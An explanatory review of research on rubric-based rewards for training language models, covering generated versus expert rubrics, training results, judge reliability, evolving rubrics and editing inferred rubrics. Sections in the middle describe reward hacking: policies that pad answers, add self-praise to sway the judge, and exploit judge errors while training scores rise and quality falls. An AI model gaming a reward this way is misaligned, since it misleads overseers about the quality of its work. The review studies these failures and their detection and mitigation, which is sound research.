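The team also had the model edit answers for one criterion at a time, which avoids most of this problem because edits to fail a criterion left 92% of the text unchanged. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had initially failed raised its expert-rubric score for only 13% to 18% of such criteria, while editing it to fail one it had initially met lowered the score for 43% to 53%. The contrast is smaller but still clear. These results also make it unlikely that the low transfer for whole rubrics is mostly due to gains and losses canceling out.

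A likely reason is that both rubrics include the obvious criteria, which a strong model already meets, while the criteria it fails are more particular to whoever wrote the rubric. In line with this, the generated criteria that the answers initially met averaged about 4.5 out of 9 in similarity to the closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those they failed. Answers from most of the other models tested showed the same pattern, but those from Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 did not.

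The study covers only generated rubrics, and its results may not carry over to inferred ones. Criteria inferred from preference pairs might transfer better, since they have at least separated real answers that people liked from ones they didn't. They might also do worse, since they can leave out whatever both answers in a pair had in common. The test would be fairly easy to apply to Xie and colleagues' 20 checks because the checks are the same for every question.

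### What happens when developers train on these rubrics?

Editing an answer is a stand-in for training. In each of the main training experiments, the rubrics stayed fixed while the policy learned.

| Study | Model trained | Source of the training rubrics | What scored the result | Compared with training on expert rubrics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Qwen2.5-7B | Generated | Physicians' rubrics | Yes |
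| Tkachenko and colleagues (Rubricon) | Qwen3.5-9B | Generated | Physicians' rubrics | No |
| Liu and colleagues (OpenRubrics) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rubric writer trained on preference pairs | HealthBench and general chat tests | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Inferred from 70 pairs | General chat tests | No |

*Rubrics as Rewards* provides the most useful comparison. The team trained the same small model with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then scored each version on 1,000 other prompts.

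| Reward during training | Score on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Generated rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the model writing them had a reference answer. Their 1.1-point lead is probably too small to matter, because another run in the paper with the same kind of rubrics scored 37.2%. The physicians' rubrics had no advantage even though the final test used rubrics by the same group of physicians. Rubrics generated without reference answers did only slightly better than a judge that used no rubric and compared each answer with the reference.

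Tkachenko and colleagues trained on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested on 500 others. The policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on the physicians' rubrics than one trained with RRD's, the strongest rival generator, and 20.5% higher than the model before training. These gains are relative; the absolute difference from RRD was 0.0315, which implies scores of roughly 0.61 before training, 0.70 with RRD and 0.73 with Rubricon. Training with either generator's rubrics therefore produced most of the improvement. The advantage over RRD remained when two other judges scored the same answers, so it didn't depend only on the judge used in training. Like the best generated rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, both sets drew on expert material, in this case example answers by physicians.

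### The evidence on inferred rubrics

Liu et al. and Xie et al. both used direct preference optimization (DPO). A judge uses the rubric to pick the better of two existing answers, and training makes the policy more likely to write answers like the chosen one. The policy doesn't get a new score for each answer it writes during training, so it has less opportunity to learn what the judge wrongly rewards. DPO is therefore a less demanding test of a rubric as a training target.

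On HealthBench, training with OpenRubrics raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8. Training with two ordinary or reasoning reward models raised it to 22.5 and 22.7. The gain is modest but real progress for a small model. Without a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics, we cannot tell how much more was possible.

Both teams also used Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. The table shows win rates, and the adjusted columns correct for style on Arena-Hard and length on AlpacaEval.

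| Source of the preference labels | Arena-Hard | Adjusted | AlpacaEval | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Generated checklists (RLCF) | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| OpenRubrics | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Xie and colleagues' rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

RLCF, an earlier method, generates a checklist for each instruction. After the adjustments, both methods that learned from preference pairs did better than RLCF, and Xie and colleagues' rubric did best of all. They attribute this to criteria that reward clarity and conciseness, so the policy gains less from padding. The comparison is encouraging for inferred rubrics, but both teams took the baseline figures from an earlier paper, and the training setups may differ in other ways. The win rates also reflect a language model's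 preferences, so they don't show whether an expert would find the answers better.

For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on inferred rubrics that physicians had corrected, which raised its score on the hard subset of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. This gain doesn't show how well the uncorrected drafts would have worked, but about a quarter of the rubrics needed more than one round of revision. Even the drafts had an advantage over most inferred rubrics, because they came from physicians' preferences. The physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so rubrics inferred from the users' choices might have needed more correction.

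### Why would training work if editing doesn't?

Editing GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to meet a generated rubric improved them little, but training on generated rubrics clearly improved small models by the physicians' standards. These results can be compared by treating HealthBench scores as shares of criteria met, though this ignores the criteria's weights and penalties. On that scale, Rubricon's training closed about 31% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, OpenRubrics closed about 3%, and editing answers to pass Opus-5's rubrics closed 11%. The editing result is therefore not unusually low, and the main question is why Rubricon's is so much higher.

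The most plausible explanation is that training teaches habits that carry over to new prompts, such as explaining the reasons for a treatment, mentioning warning signs or asking for missing information. Every training study in the table above tested the policy on prompts it had not trained on, so a fact from one training rubric, such as the right dose of sodium bicarbonate, would rarely help. General habits can raise the score on an expert's rubric even when few of the generated criteria match the expert's. By contrast, Skalnes and colleagues told the model to make only the changes that a rubric required, which leaves little room for general improvement.

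Further training results support this explanation. *Rubrics on Trial* trained three small policies on general chat prompts with machine-made rubrics. All three then scored higher on the physicians' criteria in the hard subset of HealthBench, although the training did not focus on medicine. Health-SCORE's 29 shared criteria contain few medical facts, but they also worked well as a reward. Rubricon's rubrics were useful for training even though their rankings of HealthBench answers correlated at only 0.39 with the experts' rankings.

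Differences in the models and rubrics probably matter too. A small model still has to learn basic habits, most of which GPT-5.6-Terra already has. This can't be the whole explanation, because the contrast between passing and failing also appeared with most of the other models in the editing study. The generators in that study were also given only the question, while Rubricon had physicians' example answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, access to a reference answer added 3.9 points, more than the 2.3-point difference between rubrics written by GPT-4o and those written by a 7-billion-parameter model.

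If this explanation is right, a generated rubric should help most early in training, when the policy still lacks behaviors that any sensible rubric would reward. Later, more of the remaining score gains will come from meeting criteria specific to that rubric, or from the judge's mistakes.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens later in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that combines criteria from several models. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models checked the results but had no part in the training.

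With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. This weighted share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The same problem appeared on HealthBench. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, it kept improving and reached 0.316. This is a reason for some caution about *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o mini as the judge during training.

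The judges' most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. They also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or for text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. Splitting criteria into single requirements should help with the most common mistake, whether a person or a model writes the rubric.

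Few developers can afford to have three leading models check every criterion throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have the policy write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score gave no warning. But the gap only measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

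Even with the stronger judge, models that scored answers against the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged the answers without a rubric preferred the original one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The models without a rubric have their own biases and could be wrong about some of this, though a drop in accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

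The likely cause is that most criteria rewarded an answer for containing something. All the criteria had positive weights, so a policy could add claims in the hope of meeting another criterion and would lose points for a false one only if some criterion required accuracy on that point. Penalties are an obvious remedy, but a model may not be good at writing them. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that removing the generated criteria about common errors left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2%, and suggests that writing useful penalties requires anticipating how a model will go wrong, which often takes human expertise.

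## Can a rubric change during training and still measure progress?

A developer who can't predict how a model will go wrong can watch it train and add criteria as faults appear. The new criteria may close gaps in the rubric, but they also change what the score measures.

### How a policy exploits a fixed rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric without intending to. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a prompt, and one opens with a bulleted summary. The judge gives that answer credit for being well organized, and training makes such openings more likely. If many prompts share the criterion, the policy soon opens every answer this way, regardless of what follows. Self-praise in an answer, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", can also earn credit because it sometimes convinces the judge.

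Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with fixed, generated rubrics and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on the hard subset of HealthBench, with both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the answers. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science prompts, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. Stricter judging could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

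The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a score can rise while answers get worse, either because the judge makes mistakes, which new criteria won't fix, or because the rubric has gaps, which new criteria might fix. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the judge's mistakes separately by giving a judge known biases and recording when the policy starts to exploit them.

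### Adding criteria while the policy trains

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and extend it during training. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The software pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison policy, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
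2. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights.
3. A model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scores the policy's answers against the human-written and new criteria together, and this score is the reward.

The next time the prompt comes up, the process starts again from the human-written rubric.

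One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric gives them equal scores, and the paper treats the second addition as a good quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the claim of specificity would reward an error.

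The example also bears on the paper's mathematical argument. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. If *g<sub>U</sub>* is the training update under the true reward and *g<sub>R</sub>* the update under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the sum and so tightens the limit on the error. The argument assumes that every added criterion belongs to the true reward, but the limewater claim doesn't belong to it.

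### What did the added criteria achieve?

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and math. The test rubrics for both sets contained only human-written criteria. The first two columns below show scores on those rubrics, and the other columns show win rates after training on the general prompts.

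| Reward during training | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's overall rating | 58.8 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Generated rubrics | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
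| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Online, compared with original model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Online, compared with previous step | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics is in percentage points and matches the AlpacaEval result (46.4 to 55.0). Adjusted for length, the gain is 2.4 points, or 3.5 compared with the original model.

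On the human-written test rubrics, scores rose by 2.2 points on general prompts and 2.3 on expert ones. Most of this gain did not depend on tracking changes in the policy, since criteria drawn from single answers by the original model gave 1.9 and 1.7 of those points, respectively. Comparing answers made a larger difference to the win rates, where a language model picks the winner.

Many of the added criteria were about substance and restraint. One required that an answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration," which should discourage padding. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the additions included monitoring the reaction, purifying the product and not switching languages midway. The published example also lists criteria about protecting neurons under the same question. This may only be a mistake in the figure, but a chemist reviewing the criteria would have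 caught it at once.

The method extends human-written rubrics rather than replacing them, so these results do not show that experts are unnecessary. They also do not show how well rubrics inferred from preference data work, because no person marks the better answer in each pair. The additions instead reflect the differences that o3-mini identifies as important.

### Fixed principles, new criteria

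Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, let nearly all the criteria change but keep the instructions for writing them fixed. These instructions, called a meta-rubric, specify which qualities take priority and which faults are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, a language model lists the differences and writes weighted criteria that fit both the differences and the meta-rubric. It then compares the answers on each criterion *k* and gives a verdict *v<sub>k</sub>* from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The result is the weighted average

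$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_kv_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If an answer is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 1, it scores (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25 and wins. Separate checks handle requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

Human preferences help shape the meta-rubric. Jia and colleagues start from an expert's draft, and a model proposes additions, deletions and changes. The software keeps the versions that best predict people's choices on about 2,000 pairs, and people can revise the principles for particular fields. The system doesn't use the preference labels when it writes criteria for a new pair. The team reports better results than ordinary reward models on four judging benchmarks, and gains when they used the system for training.

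The training score can't measure progress. The system compares each answer with a randomly chosen answer from the same policy, so the average score should stay near zero however good the policy becomes. A developer would need a separate test to see any improvement.

*GenRubric* changes the rubric generator instead, before any policy trains on its rubrics. A small model first learns from about 207,000 existing and synthetic examples. It then writes eight rubrics for each new question, and a fixed language model writes one answer to suit each rubric. Every valid rubric scores every answer. With *m* valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric *i* is

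$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score that rubric *j* gives to the answer written for rubric *i*, and *P<sub>j</sub>* is the highest score possible under rubric *j*. A rubric does well if its answer also satisfies the other rubrics. Smaller rewards encourage criteria that separate answers and don't duplicate each other.

For the 8-billion-parameter version, this stage raised the rank correlation with expert rubrics from 0.32 to 0.45 on 700 questions. GPT-5.2 reached 0.43, with rubrics about half as long. But among only the three answers that the expert rubric ranked highest, the correlation was 0.21. Distinctions between good answers matter most late in training, when most answers are good.

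The method generates its rubrics without using human preferences. If all eight rubrics omit the fact that a request is impossible, checking whether they agree won't reveal the omission. However, a developer can freeze the finished generator and save its rubrics to keep the standard constant while a policy trains.

### When the standard moves

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) shows how much a rubric can change during training. At step 50, the rubric for a problem about a rectangle mostly checks the outcome. At step 350, it names the substitution *y* = 24 − *x* and the resulting formula for the area. By step 700, it has separate parts for the setup, optimization, geometric justification, final value and presentation. An answer that reached the right result without the substitution might score lower at step 350 than at step 50.

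Suppose a developer saves copies of a policy, called checkpoints, at steps 200 and 400, and the rubric changes in between. The training log shows a score of 60% under version 1 and then 70% under version 2. To find out whether the policy improved, the developer scores both checkpoints' answers with both versions, using the same judge and the same prompts:

| Rubric | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
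| Version 1 | 60% | 58% |
| Version 2 | 72% | 70% |

Under either version, the policy became slightly worse. The apparent gain of 10 points splits into a change in the answers and a change in the standard:

$$70-60=\underbrace{(58-60)}_{\text{answers}}+\underbrace{(70-58)}_{\text{standard}}=-2+12$$

Rescoring doesn't always show whether the policy improved. If version 2 had given the step-200 answers 65%, the policy would have lost 2 points under one version and gained 5 under the other. Someone would then have to look at the changed criteria and decide which version better describes a good answer.

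*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) made this kind of comparison with real training runs. The policy writes eight video scripts for each request. When all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 can replace that criterion with one about a flaw it finds in some of the scripts. In one case, every script included the required elements, but some left their supernatural events unexplained, so the new criterion was about cause and effect.

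For 940 such revisions, the team had later checkpoints write new scripts for the same requests. The training judge scored these scripts on both the old criteria and their replacements.

| Criteria | At replacement | End of first pass | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| New | not reported | 90.6% | 93.1% |

Scores rose under both the old and new criteria between the two later checkpoints, even though comparing the old criteria at replacement with the new ones at the end would show a fall from 100% to 93.1%. The old criteria's drop from 100% is partly a selection effect, because the team chose cases in which all eight scripts had perfect scores, and some of those scores were probably lucky. By the end of the first pass, at least one new script fell short of full marks in 44% of the cases, so some criteria that looked saturated could still have been useful.

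### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The most common safeguard is a frozen test rubric that plays no part in training. Rezaei and colleagues used one, and so did Tian and colleagues, who scored finished scripts on twelve fixed measures. On these measures, policies trained with changing rubrics averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for policies trained with fixed rubrics. Five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. Their majority votes favored the changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13.

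Replacements that described flaws worked better than those that described desirable qualities, which averaged 74.0. *Rubrics as Rewards* found no benefit from generated criteria about common errors, but its generator had to predict the errors, while GPT-5.4 could find them in the policy's scripts.

Tian and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single revision. In this test, all requests for the same type of video shared a rubric. They continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old or the revised rubric. After 20 steps, the policy trained with the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher on the fixed measures, averaged over three types of video.

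Freezing the test rubric isn't enough if the judge is unreliable. The physicians' rubrics in the *Rubric Dropout* experiment never changed, yet the scores given by the training judge rose while those given by the stronger judge fell. A developer needs a second judge that has no part in training, at least for occasional checks. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

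Another safeguard is to keep a record of every rubric version, because old answers cannot be rescored without it. Chen and colleagues' RULERS system stores criteria in numbered bundles that cannot be changed. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a registry while their rubric for emotional support grew from seven dimensions to eleven. They then rescored existing answers to check an earlier finding that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice. The difference was 2.44 points on a ten-point scale with the original rubric and 2.53 with the expanded one. This is reassuring, but the test was not demanding because the wording of that dimension had stayed the same.

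A rubric can also combine a stable core with a changing layer. If the developer reports the core's score separately, that score stays comparable between checkpoints. Researchers have mainly tested this design as a training method, with mixed results. Online Rubrics Elicitation, which uses it, outperformed fixed rubrics. RLER, another such method, keeps the initial criteria and up to five changing ones. Tian and colleagues' adaptation of it averaged 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics, though RLER's own developers might have adapted it better. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a baseline with externally evolved criteria averaged 53.2 across five tests, barely above the 52.9 for static ones.

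Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without rewriting any, so the policy can't rely on the same shortcut every time. They score all answers to a prompt on the same criteria and use the full rubric for tests, so the scores remain comparable. Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

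The method only slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Even the policy trained on the full rubric had reached 67.5% before its decline, so stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropping criteria, but the training score did not show when to stop.

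## Can a person edit an inferred rubric and get the intended change?

Suppose a method infers the criterion "gives a thorough answer" from preference pairs. A doctor notices that it rewards padding and changes it to "gives the information the patient needs and no more." The edit takes a minute, but it only works if the judge then gives padded answers lower scores and treats other answers as before. For that, four conditions have to hold:

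- The written criteria determine the score, not just learned weights or the judge's own standards.
- The judge follows the new wording.
- Scores unrelated to the edit stay the same.
- The edit survives the next round of learning from preference data.

### Does the text determine the score?

An inferred rubric's verdicts can depend on more than its text. In Support Vector Rubrics, for example, most of the gain in accuracy came from the learned weights. The software fitted those weights to verdicts on the original wording, so a rewritten criterion would keep a weight that may no longer suit it. If the selector rarely picks that criterion for medical prompts, a doctor's edit to it will have almost no effect on the verdicts for those prompts.

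A judge may also rely on its own standards whatever the rubric says. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, provide some evidence on this. They treat a rubric as a specification for a measurement, so that changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures, and they audit rubrics on four axes:

- **Structural adequacy** is how well the criteria are written. Three models check five properties, such as whether a criterion covers a single behavior.
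- **Reliability** is whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether paraphrasing a criterion leaves the results unchanged.
- **Preference fit** is how well a judge using the rubric predicts people's choices. It also includes how many prompts the criteria apply to and whether they measure different things.
- **Adversarial robustness** is how hard it is for a bad answer to score well. One model writes answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. The "fool rate" is the share that get at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as exploits.

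The audit covers six methods. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ infer criteria from preferences, while AgentEval works from a description of the task. The sixth is the team's own method, also called PReMISE. It lists 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair, merges similar ones and keeps about 20. The table gives averages over four preference datasets. Agreement between judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

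| Method | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Pairs with mixed verdicts in five runs | Fool rate | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
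| PReMISE, first version | 4.21 | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, criteria reselected | 3.83 | 0.50 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 68.6% |

No method was best on every measure. Auto-Rubric was the most accurate and the hardest to fool, but judges using its criteria often disagreed with each other.

For editing, the most important comparison is with a judge that has no rubric. The team tested three judges with two prompt formats each, giving six settings. In one, the judge without a rubric often failed to give a usable answer. In the other five, judges averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the reselected PReMISE criteria. The judges may therefore have relied largely on standards they already had.

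Badly chosen criteria did change the judges' verdicts, though. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the first PReMISE rubric lowered one judge's accuracy from 82.0% to 73.4%. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised accuracy to 82.7%. Selecting criteria is therefore a form of editing that can have a large effect.

An edit can also fail because the criterion seldom applies. On UltraFeedback, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to an average of 3% of prompts, so rewording one would rarely matter. (The criteria in this test were evidently much narrower than the 20 general checks that Xie and colleagues published.)

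### Does the judge follow the new wording?

Bagaria and colleagues used a model to reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria, an extreme edit that should have made the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reverse its verdicts. The judge reversed them for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

Even a perfect judge might not reach 100% on this test, because an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both "recommends ibuprofen" and "recommends against ibuprofen." But the judge tested here also changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the criterion stayed the same and the answer switched from meeting it to violating it. A small, older model like this one seems a poor choice for controlling scores by editing rubric text.

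Newer judges respond much better. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had judges decide whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, which should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. They also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which should not affect the verdicts. Three annotators confirmed that the rewrites were equivalent.

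Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt changes, so the team subtracted this rerun noise from the effect of the equivalent rewrites:

$$\text{excess flips}=\text{flips after the rewrite}-\text{flips on an identical rerun}$$

| Judge | Flips, strict to lenient | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
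| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Of the 516 verdicts that flipped when the policy became more lenient, 515 flipped in the intended direction. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength," but this seems too harsh, since real changes had a far larger effect in every row. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge, had no excess flips. However, a judge could flip the wrong cases in the right direction and still do well on this test.

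These were safety policies, and inferred criteria may be more fragile. When Roy and colleagues paraphrased the criteria in their audit, the average rank correlation between results under different paraphrases ranged from 0.37 for Auto-Rubric to 0.70 for AgentEval. Some of this instability is probably random variation between runs, but an edit meant only to tidy the wording could still change the scores.

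The numbering of score levels can have the same effect. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering while keeping each level's description, then converted the scores back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores matched the original scores no more closely than scores from an ordinary rerun did, and the change affected every judge at least somewhat.

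An edit that works with one judge may fail with another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three sample essays to essay-scoring rubrics in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores for word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55 (Kendall's tau), while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

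Even a judge that understands a requirement may not apply it, as some of the judges' errors in RubricBench showed.

### Does the edit affect only what it should?

Deleting a criterion can have less effect than intended when other criteria overlap with it. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for "is concise," 3 for "leaves out unnecessary detail" and 4 for "is accurate," so that 60% of the score depends on brevity. If a developer who wants length to stop mattering deletes "is concise," its near-duplicate still accounts for 3 of the remaining 7 points, or 43%. In a system that selects a few criteria from a large bank, a near-duplicate might replace the deleted criterion.

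The judge can also interpret criteria as overlapping even when their names look distinct. In the study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool that lets people write their own rubrics for an AI to grade and revise essays, one participant noticed that the criterion for organization also led the system to edit grammar.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in rubrics, including redundancy. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics written by people or models, and refined the categories until they found no new kinds of fault. An expanded version of the work lists nine kinds. To test whether software could detect these faults, the team planted them in 60 rubrics written by people. A language model made most of the changes, and simple code deleted criteria or moved weight.

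| Fault | Example | How the team planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Clear and sufficiently detailed" | Removed measurable conditions |
| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct," with no totals given | Removed reference values or sources |
| Bundled requirements | Clarity, accuracy and brevity in one item | Merged two criteria |
| Missing criteria | Nothing checks for a required subject line | Deleted criteria |
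| Rigidity | One particular coding library is compulsory | Added an exact format or method |
| Redundancy | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" | Added a paraphrase |
| Hackability | Points for listing at least ten advantages | Substituted a count or keyword |
| Misalignment | Academic citations in a haiku | Substituted an unrequested goal |
| Wrong weights | Filename worth more than the main recommendation | Moved weight to minor criteria |

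A classifier that used 17 measures of a rubric's quality identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, excluding wrong weights. A language model asked directly was right 56.7% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic because the faults in real rubrics are often subtler and occur together.

Wrong weights were much harder to detect. When the team changed only the weights, 16 of the 17 measures did not detect the problem. Weights need their own check, including in expert-written rubrics. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics that the team could assess, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that a panel rated less necessary.

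Qi and colleagues suggest testing for redundancy by asking whether removing a criterion would change what the rubric evaluates. An editor could run this test on the judge by deleting each criterion in turn and counting how many verdicts change. If deleting either of two criteria alone changes almost no verdicts but deleting both changes many, the two probably overlap.

### Will the next round of learning undo the edit?

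Direct evidence on this is hard to find, but the way the methods work suggests that an edit may not have the intended effect. If a doctor deletes the criterion "gives a longer answer" and the developer infers a new rubric from the same preference pairs, the software may well propose it again, because the evidence for it hasn't changed. If the developer only refits the weights, a related criterion such as "covers many topics" may gain weight and have much of the same effect on scores.

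Refinement without preference data can also undo an edit. Tkachenko and colleagues write that Rubricon's automatic refinement can alternate with manual changes by experts. But Rubricon removes criteria that weak models meet clearly more often than strong ones, so it could remove a criterion that an expert added to catch a fault common in strong models, such as confidently answering impossible requests.

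A developer could lock the criteria that experts have approved, keep a list of those they have vetoed, and check whether each new proposal means the same thing as a vetoed one. Relabeling the pairs that led to a bad criterion is a more thorough fix because it corrects the data that future rounds will use, but someone has to find and review those pairs.

### What happens when people revise machine-made rubrics?

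In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Google developers revise generated rubrics for judging bug fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted each rubric from a bug report and one correct fix. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite.

The developers deleted text from 39 rubrics, modified it in 14 and added to only 3. Many drafts required unnecessary extras or the method used in the example fix, so a judge using them would reject other valid fixes.

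The team then tested the drafts and revisions on 115 fixes, 44 of which human raters considered valid. The counts for the drafts can be calculated from the reported rates.

| Rubric | Valid fixes accepted (of 44) | Invalid fixes accepted (of 71) | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 29 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Revised | 41 | 22 | 0.57 |

After the edits, the judge accepted 12 more valid fixes and only 3 more invalid ones, as the developers intended. But the raters had used the revised rubrics to decide whether each fix was valid, which favors the revisions. This could matter a lot, because in an earlier test by the same team, one person's verdicts under two different rubrics agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49).

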